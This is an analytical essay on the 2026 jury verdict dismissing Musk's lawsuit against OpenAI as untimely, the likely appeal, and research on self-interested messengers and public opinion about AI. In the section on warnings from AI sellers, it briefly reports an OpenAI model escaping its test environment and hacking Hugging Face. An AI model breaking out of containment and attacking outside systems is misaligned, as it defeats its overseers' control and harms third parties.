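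Musk replied that the breach was not complete until Microsoft's $10 billion investment in January 2023, when, by his account, OpenAI removed the caps on investors' profits. He also said he had not known about the breach earlier because OpenAI had reassured him. According to Subburam, Musk testified that Altman had responded to the 2020 post by text, saying that OpenAI was keeping to its mission as a nonprofit.

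The second reply was partly reasonable, because a donor who asks a charity's chief executive about a worrying report and receives a clear denial has some excuse for not suing immediately. But Musk had already seen the documents himself, and the structure he later complained about was public.

Musk's case on timing also conflicted with his case on the merits. Some of his best evidence of a breach was the 2019 transfer to the for-profit arm. The more convincingly he argued that this transfer had betrayed the charity, the harder it was to explain why he had waited five years to sue. He could avoid the problem by dating the real betrayal to 2023, but then he was complaining about the removal of a profit cap, which is a narrower grievance than the theft of a charity.

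The differences between the three cut-offs probably did not matter, because none of the main events in this dispute fell between August 2021 and August 2022. OpenAI relied on things that happened by March 2021, and Musk on what he learned in late 2022 and 2023. Once the jurors rejected his account of when he found out, he had sued too late under all three cut-offs.

It wasn't obvious beforehand that the jury would find Musk's claims late. OpenAI and Microsoft had asked Judge Gonzalez Rogers to reject the claims as late when they moved to dismiss the case, and again when they asked for summary judgment. She refused both times because the two sides disagreed about the facts. Subburam, whose newsletter promotes a tool that drafts legal motions with AI, had the tool argue each side and thought both motions read well. Bay City News gave ChatGPT and Grok the jury instructions, the verdict form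 and more than 30 of its own stories about the case. Piedmont Exedra reported that ChatGPT, which OpenAI makes, found that Musk had sued in time and should win, while Musk's own chatbot, Grok, ruled against him on everything. These exercises deserve little weight because none of the tools saw the witnesses. The judge's two refusals are better evidence that a jury could have found the claims timely.

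### Why the claim against Microsoft fell too

Reports differ on why Microsoft won. Daily Journal wrote that the jury found for Microsoft on the statute of limitations, and Tom's Hardware reported that every claim was too late. Musk had accused Microsoft of helping OpenAI breach a charitable trust, and Piedmont Exedra wrote that this claim failed because the trust claim itself had failed.

Piedmont Exedra's explanation is probably more precise. An official statement of the verdict quoted by Subburam lists only two claims as late, breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, and does not mention aiding and abetting.

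This may seem unfair to Musk, because the jury never found that OpenAI had kept to the terms of a trust. If OpenAI did breach one, Microsoft could have helped it do so whether or not Musk sued OpenAI in time. But a separate ruling on Microsoft's deadline would probably not have saved his claim. He had to have been unaware of Microsoft's role until at least 14 November 2021, but he had complained more than a year earlier that Microsoft had captured OpenAI. His best argument would have been that the $10 billion investment in 2023 was a new act of assistance, well within the three-year limit.

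### How people described the result

A reader has to make three inferences to get from this verdict to the conclusion that OpenAI is safe, and only the first is sound. The first is that OpenAI is not liable to Musk because he sued too late. The second is that if OpenAI is not liable, it must have kept its promises. The third is that since it promised to develop AI safely for everyone's benefit, it must be doing that.

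Most of the news coverage correctly presented the verdict as a ruling on timing. Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, reported near the top of the Fortune story that the jury had not ruled on the merits. Daily Journal made the same point in its headline, and CBS News named the statute of limitations in its own. The University of Western Australia accurately described a verdict of this kind as "a statement about timing, not purpose".

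The phrase "not liable" is accurate but easy to misunderstand. Goldman cited CNBC as reporting that the judge agreed with the jury that Altman and OpenAI were not liable, and that she dismissed the claims "as untimely". A defendant who wins because the plaintiff sued too late is legally not liable on that claim, but to most readers "not liable" for abandoning a mission can sound as if the defendant did not abandon it. Adding "because Musk sued too late" would prevent the misunderstanding.

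OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt went much further. Outside the courthouse he said, "It's not a technical decision, it's a substantive one." He said the jury had found that Musk brought his claims late because he had been "sitting on them to use them as a weapon" against a competitor. CBS News also quoted him as saying the finding confirmed that the lawsuit was a "hypocritical attempt to sabotage" OpenAI.

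Savitt was right that lateness is more than a clerical matter. The jurors had to decide what Musk knew and when, and they rejected his account, but they did not have to decide why he waited. A donor who was too busy to read his mail would have been just as late as one who was saving his claims for the right moment. The evidence about xAI made Savitt's explanation plausible, but the jury did not adopt it.

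He was wrong to say the jury had found that Musk told "stories, not facts." He added, "The facts are that OpenAI is a not-for-profit, mission-driven organization," but the jurors made no finding about OpenAI's mission. Piedmont Exedra reported the same day that Savitt's clients were happy with the decision even though it did not resolve whether they had remained true to that mission.

Of these descriptions, Savitt's came closest to presenting the verdict as a ruling on safety, because safety was part of OpenAI's mission. His description also leaves out the dispute about what OpenAI has become. The University of Western Australia argues that the nonprofit controls the company in form, but in practice OpenAI is a profit-seeking business with a charity among its shareholders. According to Piedmont Exedra, the boards of the nonprofit and the company have the same members except for one person,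 so the nonprofit is unlikely to overrule the company. The jury was never asked whether this arrangement was acceptable.

Microsoft's statement was more careful. The company welcomed the decision "to dismiss these claims as untimely", which is an accurate description of the ruling. But it overstated its case when it said that the facts and the timeline had "long been clear", because the judge had twice found them too disputed to settle without a trial.

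Musk wrote on X that the judge and jury "never actually ruled on the merits" and had decided the case on a "calendar technicality". Only the first claim is correct, though the Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) also described the verdict as "essentially on a technicality".

The deadline was more than a technicality. Legal deadlines exist partly because memories fade, and Musk, who had no signed agreement, was asking jurors to rely on people's memories of conversations from 2015 to 2017. Deadlines also let people build on arrangements that nobody has challenged. In 2019 a court could have unwound OpenAI's for-profit arm fairly easily. By 2024 investors had put in billions of dollars and employees had spent years earning shares, so unwinding it would have done far more damage.

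The public is the intended beneficiary of OpenAI's charity, and members of the public cannot sue. If OpenAI did misuse charitable assets, the public's loss is the same whether or not Musk sued on time. This is a reason to have somebody other than a donor enforce charitable promises, but it doesn't show that the deadline was unfair to Musk.

The rest of what Musk wrote was wrong or unsupported. He accused Altman and Brockman of stealing a charity and wrote, "The only question is WHEN they did it!" To find his claims late, the jurors had to decide when the alleged harm would have taken place and when he had reason to suspect it, but they did not have to agree that anyone had stolen anything. His lawyer, Steven Molo, said more accurately that there was "no finding on breach of charitable trust", though he thought the evidence for one was strong.

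Musk also called Gonzalez Rogers a "terrible activist Oakland judge" who had used the jury "as a fig leaf". The final decision was legally hers, but if she had wanted to dismiss his case as late, she could have tried to in January, when OpenAI asked her to. Instead, she sent the question to nine jurors, who agreed unanimously that he had sued too late.

Some errors were careless. The Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI* (2026) attributed the verdict to a federal grand jury, which decides whether to charge someone with a crime. *Elon Musk vows to appeal after losing his lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) described his donations as an "early investment". That mistake matters more, because the misuse of a charitable gift concerns the public, while an investor's loss is a private grievance. FindLaw wrote that the jury had concluded Musk knew before 2021 that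 OpenAI was no longer a nonprofit, but the nonprofit still exists. The relevant cut-offs were in August 2021 and August 2022, and it was enough that he should have suspected something by then.

Treating the verdict as approval of the race to build AGI is even less justified. The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026) reported that OpenAI's lawyers had argued the company needed to restructure to compete with Google DeepMind. That argument defended what OpenAI did, and the jury never had to accept or reject it. The same article suggested that Musk's own proposal for a for-profit OpenAI had "apparently caught on with the jury". It may have, since his part in discussing a for-profit was evidence of what he knew. But the jurors gave no reasons, so the verdict doesn't show whether they thought competition justified anything.

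James Rubinowitz, a New York lawyer who teaches a course on AI in litigation, told Bay City News by email that the jury "never reached a single question this trial was supposed to answer". This exaggerates slightly, because Gonzalez Rogers had expressly left the timing dispute for the trial. But hardly anyone outside the case was following the three-week trial to learn what Musk suspected in 2021.

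News reports misread the ruling less often than one might expect after such a prominent trial. The misreading came mainly from the winning side, whose lawyer had an interest in making the victory sound bigger.

### What the dismissal settles for other people

For Musk, the dismissal is a serious defeat. Unless he wins an appeal, he cannot bring these claims against these defendants again.

The ruling has much less effect on people outside the case, because a court judgment normally binds only the parties and people closely tied to them in law, such as someone who has taken over a party's rights. A judgment can also stop parties from rearguing an issue the court has decided, but this court did not decide whether OpenAI held charitable assets in trust or misused them. OpenAI therefore cannot tell another plaintiff that a jury has already cleared it on those questions.

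The jury considered what Musk knew, and did not decide when the time limit for suing began for anyone else. Musk knew more than most people because he had helped found OpenAI and had received drafts of its plans. Someone who learned of the same events later might have a later deadline.

In practice, this would not help another early donor much. OpenAI publicly announced its for-profit arm in 2019, and Musk's lawsuit made the complaint against it widely known in 2024. A donor who sued now over the same events would need a very good explanation for the delay and would also have to show that the gift came with conditions.

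An attorney general would be in a much better position than Musk. California law gives its attorney general ten years to sue over the misuse of charitable assets, compared with Musk's three. If that period began in March 2019, it would end in March 2029. The attorney general also doesn't need to prove what one donor and the founders said in emails, because the office can enforce the purposes in OpenAI's founding papers.

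New conduct can also start a new limitations period. A claim with a three-year deadline over the October 2025 restructuring would not expire until October 2028, though the plaintiff would still need standing. A person who says ChatGPT injured them has a different kind of claim, with its own deadline. Musk's loss did not end any of the dozens of lawsuits that, as the University of Western Australia noted, OpenAI was still defending after the verdict, including one over a death.

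Musk said he would appeal because the decision was "creating a precedent to loot charities", according to The American Bazaar. The jury's finding about when Musk became suspicious sets no such precedent. Other courts do not have to follow it, and even if they did, it would only mean that donors should sue promptly. Gonzalez Rogers's earlier ruling that a donor may sue to enforce a charitable trust is more useful to future donors, and the verdict left it in place. Other judges don't have to follow that ruling either, but they may find it persuasive.

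An appeal could create a precedent, which the verdict did not. If a higher court published an opinion on when a donor's time limit for suing starts, federal judges in California would have to take it seriously in later cases. A strict opinion would leave donors with less time to sue than they might now expect, so by appealing, Musk risks making the law worse for the donors he says he wants to protect.

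### The appeal

The dismissal still stands in December 2026. On the day of the verdict, Musk announced that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. The Decoder reported in its headline that he was already appealing, but its article described only the announcement. Appeals there commonly take a year or more, so even one filed promptly would probably still be undecided.

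Ordinarily, a party can appeal only when the whole case is over. The trial dealt with just three of Musk's claims, and the antitrust claims and OpenAI's counterclaims were still unresolved. Molo said he expected to ask Gonzalez Rogers for approval to appeal before those were resolved.

He would need Rule 54(b) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which allows but does not require a judge to enter a final judgment on some of the claims in a case if there is "no just reason for delay". *Wehner v. Genentech, Inc* (2022), an unrelated decision by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, notes that the Ninth Circuit has cautioned judges against doing this unless the circumstances are unusual. One reason is that appeal judges don't want to study the same facts twice.

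Musk has a decent argument that his circumstances are unusual. Gonzalez Rogers herself hurried these claims to trial, so it would be odd to then delay the appeal for years. The facts also overlap less than they might, because the antitrust claims concern investors and competition, while the appeal would be about what Musk knew before August 2021 or 2022. But OpenAI's counterclaims involve much of the same history between the parties.

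If the appeal goes ahead, much will depend on the standard of review, which is how much the higher court defers to the decision below. Appeal judges decide questions of law afresh but defer heavily on questions of fact, because they have not seen the witnesses. After the verdict, Gonzalez Rogers suggested that Musk might have difficulty on appeal because the timing question was factual, according to Reuters as cited by Goldman.

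She was probably right. Musk could argue again that Altman's reassurances misled him, but the jurors heard that argument and were not convinced. Even appeal judges who might have believed him could overturn the finding only if they concluded that the evidence could not reasonably support it, and the 2020 post alone makes that difficult.

Musk's better chance on appeal is to find a legal mistake. He could argue that the judge gave the jurors the wrong test for when his time began to run, or that she should have told them to treat the 2023 investment as a separate breach with its own deadline. He could also object to how she used the advisory jury. A federal judge who uses one is supposed to make findings of fact, not just check that the jury had enough evidence, and Musk could say she adopted the verdict too quickly to have done so. But an appeals court that agreed might just tell her to write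 out her findings, without ordering a new trial.

If Musk's appeal succeeded, he would still have to win the lawsuit. The jury never reached the merits, so the Ninth Circuit would have no finding of a breach to restore and would most likely send the case back to Gonzalez Rogers. Someone would then have to decide for the first time whether Musk's gifts created a trust and whether OpenAI breached it. The claim against Microsoft would probably return with the trust claim, but the fraud claims would not, because Musk dropped them.

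The court could also revive only one of the claims. Unjust enrichment has the shorter deadline, so it would stay dismissed if the mistake affected only the three-year claim. If Musk then proved a breach, the court would have to return to the remedies, including Altman's position on the board and Wazzan's estimate of up to $134 billion, which he had only begun to explain when the clerk interrupted.

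A second trial would still not be about whether OpenAI's technology is safe, because the claims would be the same.

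## What research on messengers and lost lawsuits predicts

Psychologists have studied self-interested speakers since the 1960s, and economists have recently measured how Musk's politics affected sales of electric cars. Their work suggests that the lawsuit damaged Musk's credibility more than it reduced public concern about AI. This prediction is based on other cases, because nobody seems to have tested this one directly.

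### Speakers with something to gain

A messenger effect occurs when people believe a message more or less because of who delivers it. *On Increasing the Persuasiveness of a Low Prestige Communicator* (Walster, Aronson and Abrahams, 1966) describes a classic experiment in which people read an interview with either a convicted criminal or a prosecutor, who argued that the courts should have more power or less. The criminal persuaded almost nobody when he argued for weaker courts, which would have suited him, but he was about as convincing as the prosecutor when he argued for stronger ones. A textbook chapter in Rozenberg Quarterly concludes more generally that people put more trust in speakers who seem to have nothing to gain.

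*Causal Inferences About Communicators and Their Effect on Opinion Change* (Eagly, Wood and Chaiken, 1978) looked at why this happens. Participants read a politician's speech on an environmental dispute after learning something about his background or his audience. He was more persuasive when he took the side they had not expected. Listeners can discount a predictable speaker because he may know only one side of the question, or because he may know both and say what suits him.

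OpenAI's cross-examination of Musk mostly tried to show that he was saying what suited him. Wallace, Wegener and Petty (2020), in *When Sources Honestly Provide Their Biased Opinion*, found that people consider a speaker less credible if they see him as biased, even if they also see him as honest. So proof that Musk really feared AI would have helped him only partly, because jurors could still have considered him one-sided.

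This research predicts different reactions to Musk's different messages. People expect the owner of xAI to want a court to dismantle OpenAI, so they should discount that request heavily. His warning that AI could kill everyone is more surprising because he sells AI, which puts him closer to the criminal who wanted tougher courts. But Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026) points out that bleak warnings can help companies raise money by suggesting that only a few firms can build such a powerful technology safely. Listeners who share that view will treat Musk's warning as advertising too. He might have been more convincing if he had offered to accept for xAI every restriction he wanted for OpenAI.

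The older experiments used short texts by people their readers had never heard of, but most Americans had an opinion of Musk long before the trial. *The Musk Partisan Effect on Tesla Sales* (Gillingham, Kotchen and colleagues, 2025) cites NBC polls in which the share of Democrats with a negative view of him rose from 28% in August 2021 to 92% in March 2025. The share of Republicans with a positive view rose from 30% to 75%. The trial could hardly have lowered his standing among Democrats much, and Republicans who liked him may have dismissed OpenAI's attacks.

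The messenger's influence also depends on how closely people are listening. Chaiken (1980), in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, gave participants either two or six arguments from a likable or an unlikable speaker. Participants who expected to discuss the topic at a later session changed their opinions more after reading six arguments than two, and the speaker's likability made no difference to them. Those who expected to discuss something else responded to likability rather than the number of arguments.

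By this logic, Musk's unpopularity should have little effect on an official deciding whether to investigate OpenAI and more on someone glancing at a headline. But even a careful listener has reason to consider Musk's self-interest.

### Whether the suspicion fades

People may forget who told them something before they forget what it was. Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, gave students articles on topics such as atomic submarines and attributed them to sources the students would trust or distrust. They attributed the submarine article to either the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer or the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. At first, a net 23% or so of students moved towards an article's view when it came from a trusted source, compared with fewer than 10% when it came from a distrusted one. Four weeks later the gap had closed. Students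 still remembered much of what they had read but no longer connected it with the source.

Psychologists call the delayed gain in persuasion by a distrusted source the sleeper effect. Later researchers often failed to reproduce it. In *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion*, Kumkale and Albarracín (2004) combined the results of many experiments and found that the effect is more likely when the message itself is strong and people learn why they should doubt the source only after taking in the message. Kelman and Hovland showed in 1953 that reminding people who the speaker was makes them discount the message again.

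These conditions make a large sleeper effect unlikely here. Musk's name is in the title of the case, so most people had a reason to doubt the argument before they heard it. His appeal and the Texas trial planned for March 2027 will remind them of that reason. A fact that circulates without his name is more likely to persuade people later. They may remember that OpenAI moved its staff and technology out of a charity, even long after they forget whose lawsuit publicized the move.

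### What Musk's politics did to electric cars

Electric cars are the best available test of whether people's dislike of Musk spreads to a cause they associate with him. For years, Tesla was the leading American maker of electric cars, and Democrats were its best customers. Then Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, campaigned for Donald Trump and ran a cost-cutting program in Trump's administration.

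Gillingham and colleagues compared new car registrations in more Democratic and more Republican counties from March 2020 to April 2025. Before the Twitter purchase, Tesla had been gaining ground faster in the Democratic counties. Afterwards the trend reversed. The counties had already been on different paths, so the economists could not simply compare the gap before and after. They used two other methods:

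- One extended the earlier trend in a straight line and measured how far actual sales fell below it. By this method, Tesla lost about 1.02 million sales.
- The other compared Teslas with other electric and hybrid cars in the same counties, and assumed that each lost Tesla sale became a sale for a competitor. This gave a loss of about 1.26 million.

Both estimates assume that Musk's politics had no effect on Republican buyers, and the economists found some support for this in surveys. By either method, his politics raised sales of competing electric and hybrid cars by 17% to 22%. By the first method, which did not assume that buyers switched, competitors gained almost one sale for every sale Tesla lost.

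The backlash against Musk also hurt the cause of cleaner cars. The competing cars included conventional hybrids, which run on gasoline, and Gillingham and colleagues estimate that without Musk's politics, California would have been on track to meet its 2026 target for zero-emission cars. Some of the drivers who rejected Tesla must therefore have bought something less clean.

The pattern was different in Germany. *Political Identity and Consumer Behaviour* (Buggle, Butschek and Tenschert, 2026) studied Musk's endorsement of the far-right party Alternative für Deutschland in December 2024, using monthly car registrations from 400 districts for January 2024 to July 2025. Tesla's sales in right-leaning districts rose by up to 30% relative to those in left-leaning ones, but its total sales fell. The paper's main estimate is that Tesla sold about 13,000 fewer cars in the first half of 2025 than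 it otherwise would have, a drop of 63%.

Buggle and colleagues found no measurable shift to other electric brands, so competitors do not seem to have picked up the customers Tesla lost. The endorsement did not make Germans avoid those brands, but if Tesla's lost customers bought gasoline cars or put off buying, electric cars as a whole lost them for a time.

The same economists checked whether left-leaning owners were selling their Teslas, and found no partisan difference in used-car listings. Selling a car is more trouble than not buying one. Similarly, people who already worried about AI had little reason to stop worrying just because Musk agreed with them. People who first heard of the issue through his lawsuit may have been easier to put off.

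Surveys can separate attitudes to Tesla from attitudes to electric cars more directly. *Liberals are less willing to buy Teslas than other electric vehicles* (Flores, Burgess and colleagues, 2025) reports five surveys of American adults between August 2023 and March 2025. Each had between 500 and 700 participants, according to *Elon Musk's political persona linked to waning interest in Teslas among liberals* (Petrova, 2025). In the last four, the researchers asked a random half about buying "a Tesla" and the other half about buying "an electric vehicle". Liberals became steadily less willing to buy a Tesla, especially if they disliked Musk. Conservatives did not want either, and Musk's move to the right did not change their minds.

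Liberals' interest in electric cars in general also fell, though by less. Amanda Carrico, one of the researchers, called this surprising in CU Boulder's *Liberals hit the brakes on buying Teslas* (2025). She wondered whether liberals were rejecting electric cars at all, because Tesla had led the market and had a better charging network than its competitors. Someone who ruled out Tesla might have thought the alternatives were not good enough yet.

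Carrico's explanation suggests that damage to a person will spread to a cause when people who reject that person have no other advocate to turn to. Concern about AI has other prominent advocates, such as Geoffrey Hinton, so people who distrust Musk can share the concern without relying on him. That is a reason to expect limited damage to the cause, at least among people who have heard of the other advocates.

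The car studies differ from the AI case in ways that mostly make them too pessimistic a guide. Buying a Tesla enriches Musk, who owns a large part of the company, and the neighbors can see the car. Neither is true of worrying about AI. The buyers were also reacting to his politics rather than to a commercial conflict of interest. The studies are more useful for predicting how Republicans will respond. Musk lost liberals without winning conservatives over to electric cars, so there is little reason to think that his popularity with Republicans will make them worry about AI.

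### Warnings from people who sell AI

Focus groups held in July and August 2026 come closest to testing Musk as a messenger on AI. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, participants listen to a message and turn a dial to show how they feel about each part.

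The first script argued that people should take catastrophic risks seriously because Musk, Altman and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had warned about them. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with an account of an OpenAI model that escaped its test environment and hacked the company Hugging Face. Risks that had sounded like conjecture now seemed plausible, and many participants were horrified.

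The first script failed with conservatives and did better with liberals, the opposite of what we would expect if dislike of Musk had been decisive. But the script named him alongside two other executives, so the result does not isolate the effect of his name. Engagious also changed other parts of the script between rounds, for example replacing a claim that AI makes people dumber with one that it is dehumanizing. The groups were meant to improve a message and were too small to measure a messenger's effect on the public.

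The practical lesson is still plausible, because an actual incident gives people a reason to worry even if they don't trust anyone's motives. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) argued that talking to people directly about extinction was unlikely to build a civil society movement, despite heavy coverage of warnings by authority figures. In the focus groups, participants supported specific safety rules whether or not they worried about a catastrophe. If that is true more widely, a discredited messenger on extinction does less harm to support for regulation than one might fear.

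### Bootleggers and Baptists

Outsiders who took Musk's side on a single motion risked their own reputations. *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), by the economist Bruce Yandle, is the best-known account of such mixed coalitions. Laws against selling alcohol on Sundays please Baptists, who disapprove of drinking, and bootleggers, who get the day's customers to themselves. The Baptists give politicians a respectable reason to pass the law, and the bootleggers can contribute money. The two groups don't have to cooperate or even speak to each other.

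Yandle's account is a good answer to OpenAI's suspicion of Encode, because it explains how a nonprofit and a competitor can agree without a secret arrangement. But it doesn't rule out such an arrangement, since Yandle's bootleggers sometimes do pay.

Yandle's coalition works best when the public mainly sees the Baptists, who make the moral argument. In *Musk v. Altman*, the bootleggers, Musk and xAI, made that argument themselves as plaintiffs, while Encode and the former employees could only file supporting briefs. Yandle was also writing about regulation, where a politician gains by pleasing both groups. A judge is not supposed to count supporters, so Yandle's theory gives no reason to think that Encode and the former employees improved Musk's chances.

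The partners also want different things from the law. Bootleggers want the legal shops to close but don't want people to drink less. Likewise, a rival plaintiff benefits most from an order that restricts OpenAI and leaves xAI alone, while a safety group would prefer rules for both. In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen used Yandle's theory to argue against AI regulation. He described the Baptists as people who sincerely fear AI and the bootleggers as executives who would profit from rules that keep out competitors.

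Yandle did not measure how joining such a coalition affects the Baptists' reputation. The nearest evidence is from politics. In *Political Endorsement by Nature and Trust in Scientific Expertise During COVID-19*, Zhang (2023) surveyed more than 4,000 Americans and told some of them that the scientific journal *Nature* had endorsed Joe Biden for president. Trump supporters who learned this trusted the journal much less and were less interested in its advice on COVID-19. Biden supporters hardly changed their view of it.

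If briefs work the same way, Encode lost trust among people who disliked Musk and gained little among those who liked him. The effect was probably small, because few members of the public had heard of Encode and it endorsed only part of a legal motion, which is much less than endorsing a person. The risk was greater among people whose opinions mattered to its work, such as legislators, but they were also more likely to read its brief.

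### What a defeat does to a cause

Losing in court can help a movement. In *Winning Through Losing*, NeJaime (2011) drew on the experience of gay rights groups and the Christian right in the United States. He argued that advocates can use a defeat to rally supporters and strengthen their group's identity, and can then tell legislators or the public that the courts have failed them. In *The Upside of Losing*, Depoorter (2013) argued that a lost case can draw attention to a problem and increase the pressure on lawmakers to fix it.

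In one famous example, Lilly Ledbetter, a supervisor at a Goodyear tire factory in Alabama, sued because the company had paid her less than men in the same job. A jury agreed with her, but in 2007 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that she had complained too late because the company had made the pay decisions years earlier. Less than two years later, Congress changed the law so that each unequal paycheck restarts the time limit for filing a complaint.

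Musk's case is less useful to reformers than Ledbetter's. Ledbetter had already persuaded a jury on the merits, and she had an obvious excuse for suing late, because employees often don't know what their colleagues earn. Musk had no favorable finding to show the public, and his delay was harder to excuse because he had received drafts of OpenAI's plans.

Other scholars doubt that even successful lawsuits do much for movements. Rosenberg (1991) argued in *The Hollow Hope* that American courts can rarely produce major social change on their own and that litigation draws movements away from political work. Albiston (2011), replying to NeJaime in *The Dark Side of Litigation as a Social Movement Strategy*, warned that going to court can weaken a movement and narrow its demands.

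Rosenberg's concern about wasted resources hardly applies here. Musk paid for the lawsuit, and there is no reason to think he would otherwise have given the money to AI safety groups. Albiston's concern about narrower demands fits better, because by the time the jury decided the case, a dispute about who should control AGI had become one about old emails and filing dates.

NeJaime's argument also depends on how advocates explain the loss afterward. They need an explanation their supporters accept, and it helps if the plaintiff is one of their own. Musk gave his own explanation, and much of it was an attack on the judge. Without defending him, safety groups could say that the verdict left open the question of OpenAI's mission. They could therefore distance themselves from his loss more easily than from one of their own, but it was also harder to use to rally supporters.

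These works can't show how often a defeat helps, because they rely on case studies and people tend to remember the defeats that led to reform. Even so, the cases make it unreasonable to assume that a loss in court must set a cause back.

### Polls before and after the trial

Americans were already uneasy about AI before the jury heard evidence. In an NBC News poll of 1,000 voters that Axios reported in March 2026, only 26% viewed AI positively. Axios also cited a May Economist/YouGov poll in which more than 70% of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly. After the verdict, Axios wrote that public trust in AI was "nosediving", but it did not show that the trial was the reason.

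By August, neither side of the lawsuit had much credibility with young adults. Wilkins (2026), in *Young People Hate AI CEOs So Passionately*, reported a CNBC survey of more than 1,000 Americans aged 18 to 34, in which 70% said they did not trust Musk to act responsibly on AI and 69% said the same of Altman. Winning the case had evidently not given Altman a lead with this group. But most respondents also distrusted the other seven executives in the survey, including some who had no part in the case, so the figures look more like a general dislike of the industry's leaders than a reaction to the trial.

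A survey taken during the trial is even less useful. Echo Group's *AI Governance Trust Crisis* (2026) reports that 45% of just 137 respondents were mainly worried about companies putting profits ahead of safety. Respondents were asked for their "main concern" in a question that first mentioned the trial and had no option for people without one. The question also did not measure whether Musk's involvement had changed anyone's mind.

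Even polls that asked identical questions in April and October could not isolate the effect of the trial, because too much else happened in 2026. The Hugging Face incident became public in the summer. In September, a resignation post by the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon helped set off a public panic about extinction, which Axios described in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Coxon had given up a job at an AI company, so the reaction fits the research on speakers who act against their own interest, though a single episode is weak evidence.

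Opinion can also move quickly in the other direction. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump's Handling* (2026) found that the share of Americans who viewed AI favorably rose from 42% to 46% in the month to early October, while the share who viewed it unfavorably fell from 51% to 45%. Net favorability therefore rose ten points with no trial going on, although some of that may be sampling error. Observers could easily have attributed a change of that size in May to Musk.

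Comparing people who followed the trial with people who ignored it would not show the trial's effect, because those who followed it were probably already more interested in AI or in Musk. Researchers would have had to interview the same people before and after the trial, and they would still need a way to separate its effect from that of other news.

An experiment would be more informative and is still possible. Researchers could give people the same account of OpenAI's restructuring and randomly attribute the complaint to Musk, a former employee, a state attorney general or no named person. They could ask separately about trust in the speaker, trust in OpenAI, worry about AI and support for regulation. If Musk's name lowered only trust in the speaker, the damage would be limited to him. Telling some participants that he lost because he sued too late, and others only that he lost, would test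 whether people treat a defeat on timing as a judgment on safety. Telling some participants that a safety group filed a brief on his side would test whether his reputation affects how people see the group.

Such a study would not be hard to run. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) tested messages about AI's effect on the environment in an online experiment with 2,142 Americans. Positive messages made people more optimistic and less willing to support regulation. If a short text can shift support for regulation, an experiment of similar size could probably detect a large effect of Musk's name, though it might miss a small one.

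## What critics of OpenAI gained from the lawsuit

Musk's lawyers obtained documents showing what OpenAI's leaders wrote in 2017, so people who distrust Musk do not have to take his word for it. Nonprofits and former employees had written letters and filed briefs, but they could not force OpenAI to hand over its files or its executives to answer questions under oath. A plaintiff whose case survives the early rulings can do both. When Judge Gonzalez Rogers offered an early trial in March 2025, Local News Matters noted that Musk would have a chance to get internal documents and question key people. It added that the judge had separated his motives from the question that affected the public, whether OpenAI was keeping to its charitable purpose.

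Evidence of this kind is expensive to get. More than two years passed between Musk's first complaint and the verdict, and few charities could have paid lawyers to fight OpenAI and Microsoft for that long. Musk's hostility to OpenAI also kept him going. Two days before jury selection, he allegedly texted Brockman about a settlement. Brockman suggested that both sides drop their claims, and Musk answered that Brockman and Altman would soon be "the most hated men in America". Local News Matters reported that the judge kept the exchange from the jury because OpenAI had not raised it while Musk was on the stand. A more reasonable plaintiff might have settled, and then nobody would have testified.

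Other critics made some use of the lawsuit even before Musk had any internal documents. The consumer group Public Citizen cited his first complaint in *New Musk Lawsuit Provides Evidence that OpenAI Has Abandoned its Nonprofit Mission*, which urged California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to investigate OpenAI. The gain was small because Public Citizen had asked Bonta to look into OpenAI earlier that year, and a complaint contains allegations rather than evidence.

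### What the documents and testimony revealed

Brockman's notes from 6 November 2017 are the best known of the documents. Musk's lawyers quoted the most damaging lines in a court filing, and OpenAI published longer extracts in *The truth Elon left out* (2026). Each side chose passages that helped it, so the public probably saw more of the notes than either side would have released alone.

Brockman wrote that he could not see OpenAI becoming a for-profit "without a very nasty fight", and that Musk's story would "correctly be that we weren't honest with him". He also thought it would be "wrong to steal the non-profit from him" by converting without him, and that doing so would be "pretty morally bankrupt".

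OpenAI explains these lines by pointing to Musk's demands at the time. He wanted Brockman and Sutskever to commit to the nonprofit by giving him two more board seats, agreeing not to quit for a while and signing a promise not to poach staff. OpenAI says they never accepted, because they thought it would be deceptive to agree and then set up a for-profit without him. The longer extracts partly support this, since in context Brockman's remark about "a lie" looks like a reason for not making the promise. But he also predicted that Musk would have a justified complaint about their honesty, and the surrounding text doesn't explain that away.

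The notes are mainly evidence about how OpenAI's leaders treated a donor. They also matter somewhat for safety because OpenAI has described nonprofit control as a safeguard. By late 2017, Brockman's list of options put a for-profit with a suitable control structure first and a well-funded nonprofit second.

The lawsuit gave OpenAI's critics testimony about Brockman's fortune. He acknowledged that his stake in the for-profit was worth more than $20 billion, perhaps closer to $30 billion, according to Axios' *The death of AI idealism*. He had invested no money to get it. In August 2017 he had written in his journal, "Financially, what will take me to 1B?" Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, asked whether he had given back the other $29 billion, and Brockman conceded he had not.

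Brockman's stake gave him an incentive to release products quickly, but it is not evidence that he ever overruled a safety concern to protect his shares. He responded that the nonprofit had a stake worth as much as $200 billion and could do a great deal of good with it. Nathan Calvin of Encode replied in WIRED's *The Real Losers of the Musk v. Altman Trial* that the nonprofit also has a governance role, and that money is useful for its mission but "is not the goal in and of itself".

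Several witnesses questioned Altman's honesty. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026) reported that two former directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, testified about concerns over his truthfulness. Musk's lawyers also used testimony from Sutskever and from Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. According to The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit*, Sutskever said he had spent months collecting evidence of a pattern of deception, and Altman admitted telling "the occasional lie". Altman told the court he believed he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson".

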